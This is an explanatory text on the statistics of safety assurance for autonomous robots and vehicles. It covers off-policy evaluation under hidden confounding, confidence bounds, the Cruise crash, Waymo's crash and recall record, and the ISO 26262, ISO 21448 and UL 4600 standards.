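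Suppose the delivery robot's operator hears live audio that the robot doesn't record. On 10% of passes by a driveway, the operator hears a car about to pull out, and waits. On the other 90%, the robot goes ahead safely. The maker wants to evaluate a policy that always goes ahead. Each logged run in which the robot went ahead gets a weight of 1/0.9, so the estimated success rate is 0.9 × 1/0.9 = 100%. The real rate is 90%, and collecting more logs won't correct the estimate.

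Other sensors can sometimes make up for one the learner lacks. In an example by Kumor and colleagues, a driver responds to horns whose sound depends on where other vehicles are around the car. A learner with an all-round view can work out when the horns sound and match the driver's perfect score of 1. Without side cameras, it cannot learn a policy that scores above 0.5.

When the missing information cannot be recovered, an analyst can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that a hidden cause can multiply the odds of choosing one action over another by at most Γ, then find the worst policy performance consistent with the logs and that limit. If an operator goes ahead 95% of the time when the street is quiet and 50% of the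 time after hearing an engine, the odds of going ahead are 19 to 1 and 1 to 1, so Γ would have to be at least 19.

Much weaker influences can ruin an estimate if they persist through a long run. In one of the team's examples, a hidden condition is present on half of all runs and alone decides the outcome, so the actions make no difference. With Γ = 1.2, the condition raises the probability of one action from 47.7% to 52.3% at each step. A policy that always chooses that action has a true expected return of 0.5, but reweighting the logs gives an estimate of 0.86 for runs of 20 decisions and over 0.999 for runs of 100, even with unlimited data.

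Weather could plausibly be such a hidden condition, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) treats it as one in a highway-driving experiment. Bennett and colleagues' method can also handle hidden causes, but it assumes they vary independently from step to step, whereas rain may last the whole trip. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for tasks with no fixed end and demonstrates them in a grid world.

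The bounds are more useful if the hidden cause affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in which unrecorded illnesses influenced only the first choice, whether to give antibiotics. The true Γ was 5, and their method showed that the policy with antibiotics was better for values of Γ up to 5.6, while a simpler bound failed above 1.75. A robot whose operator approves each road crossing before software takes over might fit this pattern. However, the maker would do better to record everything the operator sees and hears in its own fleet.

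### Makers test more than one candidate

As with bounds from logged data, a 5% error level covers only one candidate, tested once. If 20 unsafe candidates are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The same arithmetic applies to a maker that restarts its count of trials from zero after every failure.

Dividing δ by the number of candidates restores the guarantee, even if all the tests use the same data. With 20 candidates, each gets an error level of 0.25%, which roughly doubles the limit after a series of clean runs. The maker can instead keep the full 5% by splitting its data, as Thomas and colleagues' policy improvement method does, but it then needs new test data for the next design.

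Checking results as they arrive causes a similar problem. A maker that computes the bound every evening and stops at the first good one has many chances to get a good bound by luck. A confidence sequence prevents this by giving a bound after every run, with a 95% probability that all the bounds are correct at once.

One way to construct it compares how well each possible failure rate p explains the results with the average over all rates from 0 to 1. If p is the true rate, the ratio of that average to the likelihood under p has an expected value of 1 after every run. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Rejecting every p whose ratio reaches 20 gives, after n clean runs, an upper limit of

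p = 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n).

| Clean runs | One candidate, one planned test | 20 candidates, δ divided equally | One candidate, checked after every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.060% | 0.12% |

The maker can watch the results and stop at any time, but after 10,000 clean runs its limit is about four times as high. Neither correction works if the maker leaves failed candidates out of its report, so an assessor needs the full record of tests.

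### The policy and its sensors change

A bound applies to the version of the policy that the maker evaluated. A fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day and gets new software every two weeks collects 28,000 trips per version. Even if all of them are independent and free of failures, the upper bound on each version's failure rate is about 0.011%, and trips by earlier versions can't lower it without a further argument. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues want safety cases that engineers can update quickly enough for such releases (*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

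If both versions are deterministic, the maker can replay the old version's logs through the new software and count the trips on which any command would have differed. On all other trips the two versions would have behaved identically, so the new failure rate is at most the old rate plus the share of trips with a difference. If that share is 1%, an upper bound of 0.03% on the old failure rate becomes 1.03% for the new one, so the argument is useful only for updates that change commands on very few trips.

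Adding a safety margin can invalidate the evidence for the margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that allow for errors in a learned model of how the machine moves. Engineers measure the errors on test runs and build a 95% margin into the controller. But the new controller takes the machine into different situations, where the model may be less accurate.

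In the team's example, the model predicts the reverse of the controls' real effect. The test controller happens to push the machine away from danger, so every test run is safe. The controller with the margin pushes the machine towards danger because the model predicts that direction is safe. The team's remedy is to limit how much the model's error can grow with each update and to collect new data before the next one.

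Hardware can change while the software stays the same. *CORE-RL* tested this with a simulated robot that moves towards goals and incurs a cost for unsafe behaviour. One policy failed in 2.9% of 10,000 runs, and the upper bound on its failure rate was 3.3%, which met the 5% threshold for approval. The policy failed in 3.0% of runs with noise set at 10% of each actuator's range, and in 68% when the sensors had the same level of noise as well.

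The paper's remedy is to test a grid of noise levels and approve only those where the policy passes. It divides a total error level of 10% among nine settings, which would roughly double the limit after clean runs. The approval covers only the settings tested, so the maker needs a way to detect when wear pushes a sensor's noise outside that range.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how these assumptions can matter after deployment. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed it from investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, the robotaxi company. A woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane.

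The robotaxi's software had been tracking the woman and the other car, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for this. The robotaxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

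If Cruise had held a valid 95% upper limit on collisions per trip, one crash would not have contradicted it, because any limit above zero allows some crashes. The chief executive reasoned similarly when he called the crash an "extremely rare event" and weighed it against the company's overall safety record. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so the car had behaved as its design allowed in a situation that some staff called unrealistic.

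The assumption that the policy stays fixed is the easiest to fault. Trips with a safety driver on board measure the car and driver together. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the Cruise robotaxi from dragging a pedestrian, and perhaps the first impact, and that Cruise probably removed safety drivers too early. A bound from supervised trips would not have covered the driverless car unless the analyst had scored each trip by what would have happened without the driver's interventions.

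The recorded outcome was unreliable too. Cruise first classified the crash as minor, although remote staff had connected to the car while it was still pulling over. Its crisis team did not receive a clear message about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, and the company omitted the dragging from its first report to the federal regulator. An analyst using that night's label in an off-policy estimate would have recorded the crash as a minor collision.

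Even with a correct label, a count of trips with collisions would not have reflected the decision to pull over, because the trip already counted as a failure at the first impact. To assess that decision, Cruise would have needed a separate bound on how often the car moves after a collision before anyone has checked for people underneath. Only real or staged collisions provide data for such a bound.

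## How much data would it take to bound rare, serious harm?

Even if every assumption holds, deaths and serious injuries are so rare that a maker may need decades of driving to put a useful upper limit on their rate. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the rate is below a target r, the maker therefore needs about 3/r miles, hours or trips without a failure.

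### Miles and hours without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did this calculation for cars. They used an American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive

3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

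The latest full-year rate from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, for 2025. A fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. At the rate of 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026, it would need 303 million. Injuries are far more common, so bounding their rate takes much less driving. At Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough.

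A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still fail this test. If its true death rate is half the 2025 figure, it has a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. At a tenth of the human rate, the chance is 74%. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 431 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes longer still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Their hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), *Driving to Safety* also estimated that demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. The 2020 paper criticises this estimate, and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.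 After one death, for example, the bell curve gives an upper limit of 2.6 expected deaths, while the exact limit is 4.7. The objection matters less at 5 billion miles, because a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have about 44 deaths over that distance.

The European Union's rules for automated vehicles give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target. At 25 mph, that is a little over a third of the 2025 American rate. It takes about 30 million hours of operation without a death to show that a machine meets the target. If the delivery company's 100 robots each made 20 half-hour trips a day, they would need 82 years to log that many hours.

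Neither off-policy evaluation nor a posterior over rewards reduces the amount of data needed. If the new policy differs so much from the old one that a million logged runs provide only as much information as 50,000 runs of the new policy, the maker needs roughly 20 times as many logged hours as it would need hours of running the new policy. A posterior over rewards is inferred from people's choices, which contain information about how bad they think a collision is but not about how often the new policy will have one.

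### What Waymo's fleet has shown

One company, the robotaxi operator Waymo, has driven far enough to study serious injuries. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is almost the distance in the calculation above, but the calculation also requires that nobody died. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

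For other outcomes, it compares its crash count with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences. The intervals are exact Poisson limits that ignore any uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Human drivers, expected crashes | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
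| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

The human benchmark adds uncertainty that these intervals leave out. Waymo builds it from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also assumes that 32% are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and the available data don't allow an adjustment for time of day.

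In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently compared Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group. They read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco.

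The two studies also use different benchmarks for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland, and they don't correct for unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark can therefore affect the result far more than sampling error does. Both studies still found a lower injury crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers, and Teoh and colleagues put it 81% lower across all cities.

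Part of that reduction occurred because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't make a deployment safe, and that their results may not apply to new cities or other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage but other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

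A critic quoted by Northeastern Global News (2025) called it "a leap" to conclude from Waymo's statistics that its cars are safer than humans. The criticism is fair for deaths but weaker for serious injuries, because the human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the upper end of the interval to reach the true human rate.

All of this evidence comes from cars that were already carrying passengers. Waymo pools the miles from every software release and uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new release is ready. At its current pace of over 4 million miles a week, a single release would need more than a year to reach 272 million miles.

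Waymo broadly deployed one software release in mid-September 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November. NHTSA estimated at the time that the fleet drove about 2 million miles a week, so the release covered roughly 14 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 21 per 100 million miles, almost 20 times the human rate.

To use miles driven before an update, an assessor needs a reason to believe that the update made nothing worse. If she assigns a 95% probability that the old version meets the target and a 90% probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the probability that the new version meets the target is at least 85%. The evidence for the 90% has to come from something other than the mileage.

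### Trials of physical robots

Robot laboratories usually run tens or hundreds of trials. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* presents a method that lets the user choose the confidence level and how tight the bound should be, and is designed to use as few trials as possible. But no method can improve on the zero-failure limit if each trial records only success or failure. A robot that fails 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of completing 50 trials without a failure. A method that gave a limit below 5% after 50 such trials would therefore be wrong too often for this robot.

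| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Running time at 2 minutes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | above 5.8% | 1.7 hours |
| 300 | above 1% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 3 million | above 1 in a million | 11 years |

Recording how well each trial went provides more information. After 50 trials, a maker can be 95% confident that at most 5.8% of future trials will be worse than the worst one so far. Those worse trials could still be arbitrarily bad, so for a robot near people they could include every serious injury.

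Comparing two policies also becomes harder as failures become rarer. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 trials of each policy, while distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes 356. Snyder and colleagues proposed a sequential test in 2025 that lets researchers stop as soon as the difference is clear. It saves trials when the policies differ a lot, but it can't distinguish two policies that have not yet failed.

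### Getting by with less driving

In an email quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence. Other evidence can reduce the driving distance needed, but using it requires further assumptions.

A maker can stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000, somebody steps out from behind a parked van into the delivery robot's path. To show that such encounters cause a collision on fewer than one trip in a million, the maker would need about 3 million ordinary trips. If it instead staged the encounter 300 times and the robot avoided the person every time, that would show a collision rate below 1% per encounter, which is fewer than one collision per million trips.

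This is importance sampling again, but the weights correct for how often the situation occurs instead of how often the policy chooses an action. The tester might make someone step out on half of all simulated trips. Each of those trips then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.

The method assumes that the maker knows how often the situation occurs. If people actually step out on one trip in 2,000, the limit is five times too low. The staged encounters must also resemble real ones, and the limit covers only the situations that somebody thought to stage. Some Cruise staff called the circumstances of the 2023 crash unrealistic, so they might have left such a crash off any list of scenarios they drew up.

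Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such a test can show that software avoids fatal mistakes that people make, but it can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes.

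Another shortcut is to use near misses, which are much more common than collisions. Extreme-value theory is a branch of statistics that fits a curve to the most extreme observations and extends it beyond them. Suppose the robot comes within 50 cm of a person on 1,000 of a million passes, and within 25 cm on 30 of them. The maker would use the fitted curve to estimate how often the gap will shrink to zero.

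The usual model for this is the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the chance that a gap below 50 cm falls short by more than y as

P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. Many values of ξ fit the two counts exactly, because σ can adjust to match.

| ξ | Predicted collisions per million passes |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 (an exponential curve) | 0.9 |
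| 0.2 | 3.9 |

With data on only 30 of the closest passes, the maker would struggle to tell these values apart. The extrapolation also assumes that collisions are the extreme end of the process that produces near misses. A robot that usually keeps its distance but fails to detect people lying on the ground could have few near misses and still run somebody over.

A simulator can produce millions of runs, but its errors need correcting. In the simplest method, the tester repeats some of the simulated runs on the real robot, subtracts each simulated result from the real one, and averages the differences. Adding this average difference to the average of all the simulated runs corrects the simulator's bias.

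This works well for ordinary success rates. Suppose the real robot succeeds 70% of the time, and the simulator gives the wrong result in 10% of runs, equally often in each direction. With unlimited simulated runs, the only sampling variance comes from the differences between real and simulated results. That variance is 0.10, compared with 0.21 for the real results alone, so the tester needs about half as many real trials.

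The saving largely disappears for rare harm. If simulation and reality agree in all 1,000 paired runs, the simulator could still miss a real failure in up to 0.3% of runs, at 95% confidence. Adding a billion simulated runs doesn't reduce that figure. To claim a lower figure, the maker has to assume that the simulator includes every important cause of harm.

Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and co-authors have developed another approach, conservative Bayesian inference, for assessors who have some prior evidence but can't justify a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only part of the prior, such as a probability θ that the true failure rate is no higher than ε. The method then finds the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

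After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the target rate p*, where an unacceptable system is most likely to get through the test. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the system is unacceptable by exp(−(p* − ε)n). For a 95% posterior probability that the rate is no higher than p*, those odds have to fall to 1 in 19, so

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p* − ε).

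If p* is the 2025 American death rate and ε is a tenth of it, the formula gives the following distances.

| Prior probability that the fleet is at least ten times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519 million |
| 50% | 297 million |
| 80% | 157 million |
| 90% | 75 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs more miles than Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires. She needs fewer only if she already has strong grounds for confidence, such as a careful development process or thorough scenario tests, and she has to justify starting at 80% or 90%. Unlike the prior equivalent to 900 clean runs in the delivery robot example, this prior adds no evidence beyond what she has stated.

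If a death occurs, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly zero. The death rules out that rate, so the guaranteed posterior probability drops to zero. To avoid this, the assessor also has to assume a minimum failure rate above zero, for instance because some crashes are unavoidable.

### Average risk and the school-bus recall

Even a maker that collected enough data could still have a dangerous product. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that being safer than human drivers on average is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses.

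Their first concern is that risk may shift to pedestrians, road workers or people with limited mobility even as total harm falls. They also expect people to reject a pattern of harm that the maker could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if average safety is good. Because every car in a fleet runs the same software, one faulty update can cause many severe crashes before the maker withdraws it.

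An overall rate can be fairly precise while the rate for one group remains very uncertain. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset has 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its benchmark, so the estimate from the small sample was probably misleading. But for several years, nobody could have used crash counts like those to rule out a higher risk to cyclists.

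Waymo's December 2025 recall resembles the school-bus example. In many American states, drivers must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. The software had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and the software began to classify cars that were correctly waiting as blocking the bus.

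The fault affected all 3,067 vehicles with that software. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and knew of 12 citations but no collisions. None of the citations would have appeared in its crash comparison, so the defect would not have worsened a valid bound on its crash rate.

The violations continued after the fix. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 by late January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one from 12 January. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to investigate whether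 the fix had worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

The case supports Koopman and Widen's claim that a good average doesn't excuse a specific defect. It doesn't show that risk moved onto children, because people also pass school buses illegally, and five other vehicles passed the same bus during the January incident. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per school bus encounter for both Waymo cars and human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human passing rates before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include them.

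Those who favour judging automated cars by net risk can point to the harm that a strict response would cause. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 study by Kalra and Groves that popularised the idea of deploying automated cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Waymo estimates that its fleet now prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The defect caused no known collisions, but taking every car off the road from mid-September 2025 until the fix was complete would have meant three or four more serious-injury crashes, allowing for the fleet's smaller scale at the time and assuming human drivers had covered the same miles.

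However, critics of the school-bus behaviour have asked for much less than that. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman wants Waymo to stop operating around school buses, and the Austin and Atlanta districts asked it to suspend rides during school pick-up and drop-off. Either measure would keep most of the safety benefit. Waymo itself recalled the software despite its good average record. When it announced the recall, it cited "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians", as Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports.

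Waymo has since had to correct other faults. In November 2026, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

Behaviour of this kind is much easier to bound than the injuries it might cause. About 3,000 encounters with a stopped school bus without a violation would bound the violation rate at 0.1%. At five minutes per encounter with a hired bus, this would take 250 hours, which a maker could complete before a major release. The tests would need to vary the road, the light and the surrounding traffic. They would also need to include the remote staff, because the car in the January incident drove on only after one of them gave it the wrong answer.

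## What do ISO 26262, UL 4600 and other safety standards count as evidence?

A maker that has bounded how often its vehicle passes a stopped school bus must still include that number in a safety assessment. Most assessments follow published safety standards, which specify the hazards a maker must consider and the evidence it must produce. Committees of engineers write these standards, mostly under the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

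For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, such as a failed brake controller, while ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough. Neither applies to a pavement robot, so suppose the delivery company also builds a driverless van and trains its policy on a reward learned from people's choices.

### ISO 26262: faults and integrity levels

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers first list the ways each function could fail, then rate each failure for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter, and controllability is how hard it would be for a driver or anyone else to avoid the harm.

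The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. If the van's brakes released by themselves in town, the level would be D, because somebody could die (severity 3), the van spends most of its time in town (exposure 4) and nobody is on board to steer away (controllability 3). With a driver who could usually avoid the crash, controllability would be 2 and the level would be C.

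ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for random hardware failures. At level D, failures that could violate a safety goal must occur less than once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Showing this on the road with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, so engineers instead add up known failure rates for the chips, sensors and connectors, and allow for the failures that built-in checks would catch.

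ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate for software, because software errors aren't random in the way that hardware failures are. The evidence is mainly a record that the developers wrote requirements, reviewed the design, searched the code for errors without running it, and tested every requirement. At level D, the standard also strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in the code's decisions can change the outcome.

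A neural network can pass that last check with tests that show little about how it behaves. The code that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition, with very few decisions, so a handful of tests may cover all of it. But the van's behaviour depends on millions of numbers produced by training.

Developers must also be able to trace each safety goal through the requirements and the code to a test. In hand-written software, the goal of not hitting pedestrians might lead to a requirement to brake whenever someone is about to enter the van's path. A particular function does the braking, and particular tests check it.

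A learned reward breaks this chain in two places. The safety goal enters the system only through people's choices between clips, so no document states when the van should brake. Braking also can't be traced to an identifiable group of weights in the network, and retraining may change every weight.

The developers could still write a requirement for the finished policy, such as braking in at least 99.9% of such encounters, and use a confidence bound to show that the policy meets it. But they would also have to argue that their requirements cover everything that matters. A developer who learned the reward because good driving was too hard to write down will struggle to write a complete set of requirements.

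Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, finds the same difficulty in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics from which ISO 26262 derives. The techniques in IEC 61508 don't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. Ladkin writes that statistical evaluation could in theory fill the gap, but that its use for safety-related software is controversial. An annex to IEC 61508 describes how to rate existing software from a record of failure-free operation, using much the same arithmetic as the bound on clean runs.

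ISO 26262 also has a place for such statistics, in its "proven in use" argument for reusing a component that is already in service. At level D, the maker must show with 70% confidence that potentially dangerous incidents occur less than once in a billion hours. That takes

−ln(1 − 0.7) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 billion hours

without an incident. At 25 mph, this is 30 billion miles, about 110 times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by the end of June 2026. The component and its use must also stay essentially the same, which rules out a policy that the maker retrains every few weeks.

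The current edition of ISO 26262 is the second, from 2018. The third is expected in the second quarter of 2028, according to *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), a summary of the committees' work by the consultancy Omnex. The summary lists machine learning validation, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps the committees still have to address.

### ISO 21448: a working system that isn't good enough

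Suppose the van drives through a gap just ahead of a pedestrian and hits her, although every chip worked and the software ran exactly as written. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this crash, because it excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers it instead.

This standard concerns "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in the specification or in how well the components perform. A camera system that misses pedestrians in fog has a performance insufficiency. A learned reward replaces a written description of good driving, so a reward that omits an important harm is arguably an insufficiency of specification. ISO (2022) excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse of a feature, among other things, but none of its listed exclusions covers a badly learned reward.

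Developers look for scenarios in which the system behaves dangerously, then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They also have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including from scenarios nobody has thought of. For this they need an acceptance criterion and a validation target.

An acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable. It can be qualitative or quantitative, and Wagner and Carlan cite the standard's example of a maximum number of incidents per hour. They add that what counts as unreasonable risk depends on the organisation's appetite for risk. The validation target is the amount of testing, in hours or representative miles, that would show the system meets the criterion. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) notes that developers rely heavily on databases of road deaths and recordings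 of ordinary driving to choose a criterion.

A statistical bound fits here better than anywhere else in the automotive standards. Suppose the company accepts at most one serious injury per 10 million hours from failures to yield. Testing for injuries directly would take 30 million hours without one. But a failure to yield doesn't always injure someone. If one failure in 10 leads to a collision, and one such collision in 10 causes a serious injury, the van can fail to yield up to

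10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ times per hour

and still meet the criterion. The validation target is then about 300,000 hours without a failure to yield. A hundred vans driving 10 hours a day would reach it in 300 days, instead of 82 years.

The saving depends on the two factors of 0.1, which need their own evidence. If pedestrians learn to trust the vans and stop watching them, one failure in three might lead to a collision. The injury rate would then be more than three times the company's limit, even though the bound on failures to yield would still be correct. The factors may also be higher when the van performs badly. In fog, for instance, the van is more likely to fail to detect a pedestrian, and the pedestrian is less likely to see the van.

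Hours of ordinary driving have an advantage over staged tests because they include unforeseen scenarios about as often as these occur on the road. An off-policy bound could replace some of those hours if the new policy stays close to the one that generated the logs and the logs record failures to yield.

A bound on learned return doesn't show that a system meets the acceptance criterion, because the criterion concerns harm and the return has no fixed relation to harm. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala describes a similar problem with pedestrian detectors. A detector with 95% accuracy overall can be much less accurate for pedestrians of some ages or in some styles of clothing. He calls it an open question how to set acceptable performance for a learned model from criteria for the whole vehicle, and he first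 checks whether any proposed metric helps to answer it.

Engineers also have to interpret what the standard requires of quantitative validation. Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examined this question for the German Aerospace Center and proposed changes to the standard's risk terms and validation guidance. The 2022 edition is still current, and Omnex expects a formal draft of its replacement only in late 2028.

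### UL 4600: a safety case without a pass mark

UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision, so it could apply to the pavement robot as well as the van. Koopman, its lead technical contributor, explained in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardises the safety case rather than the product.

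Most of UL 4600 is a long list of things a maker might overlook, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt. Each clause contains a requirement, followed by prompts that range from mandatory to recommended. The maker has to address the prompts relevant to its product.

UL 4600 covers the validation of any machine learning used in life-critical functions. According to UL, it sets no acceptable level of risk, defines no pass or fail criteria, and prescribes no particular technology. A manufacturer must therefore argue that its learned policy is fit for use, but can choose how.

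A confidence bound or a posterior bound is admissible in that argument if the maker can explain which claim it supports and why its assumptions hold. But two makers could both conform even if one bounds failures to yield at 95% confidence and the other bounds a learned return at 80%. The assessor has to decide whether either bound supports a claim about safety.

Conformance to UL 4600 requires a self-audit and an independent assessment. The assessor may be an employee of the maker, although Koopman encourages makers to use an outside firm. There is no special certificate, and a company need not announce that it conforms. ULSE, the part of UL that publishes the standard, notes that companies may use it as guidance rather than as a certification programme. Waymo and the truck developer Aurora both refer to UL 4600 in their published safety documents.

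The standard also requires monitoring after launch through safety performance indicators. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these from evidence, which a maker generally collects before an assessment to support a claim. Indicators are used to detect signs that the claim might be false. Some indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, measure harm or risk directly. Others, such as how often the cameras miss an object, may give an earlier warning.

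At launch there is too little data for much confidence in any of them. Wagner and Carlan consider it unrealistic to demand conclusive proof from the outset that a risk target is met. Their approach combines testing, careful engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from operation. The maker may ground the fleet if an indicator is violated.

A bound could help set the alarm level for an indicator. Suppose the safety case claims that the pavement robots fail to yield on at most one trip in 10,000. A fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day should average no more than 6 failures in 30 days. If the claim is true and the trips are independent, an alarm set at 11 failures would go off in less than 5% of 30-day periods. If the true rate were twice the claimed one, it would go off in about 65% of them.

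The third and current edition of UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added coverage of driverless trucks (ULSE, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

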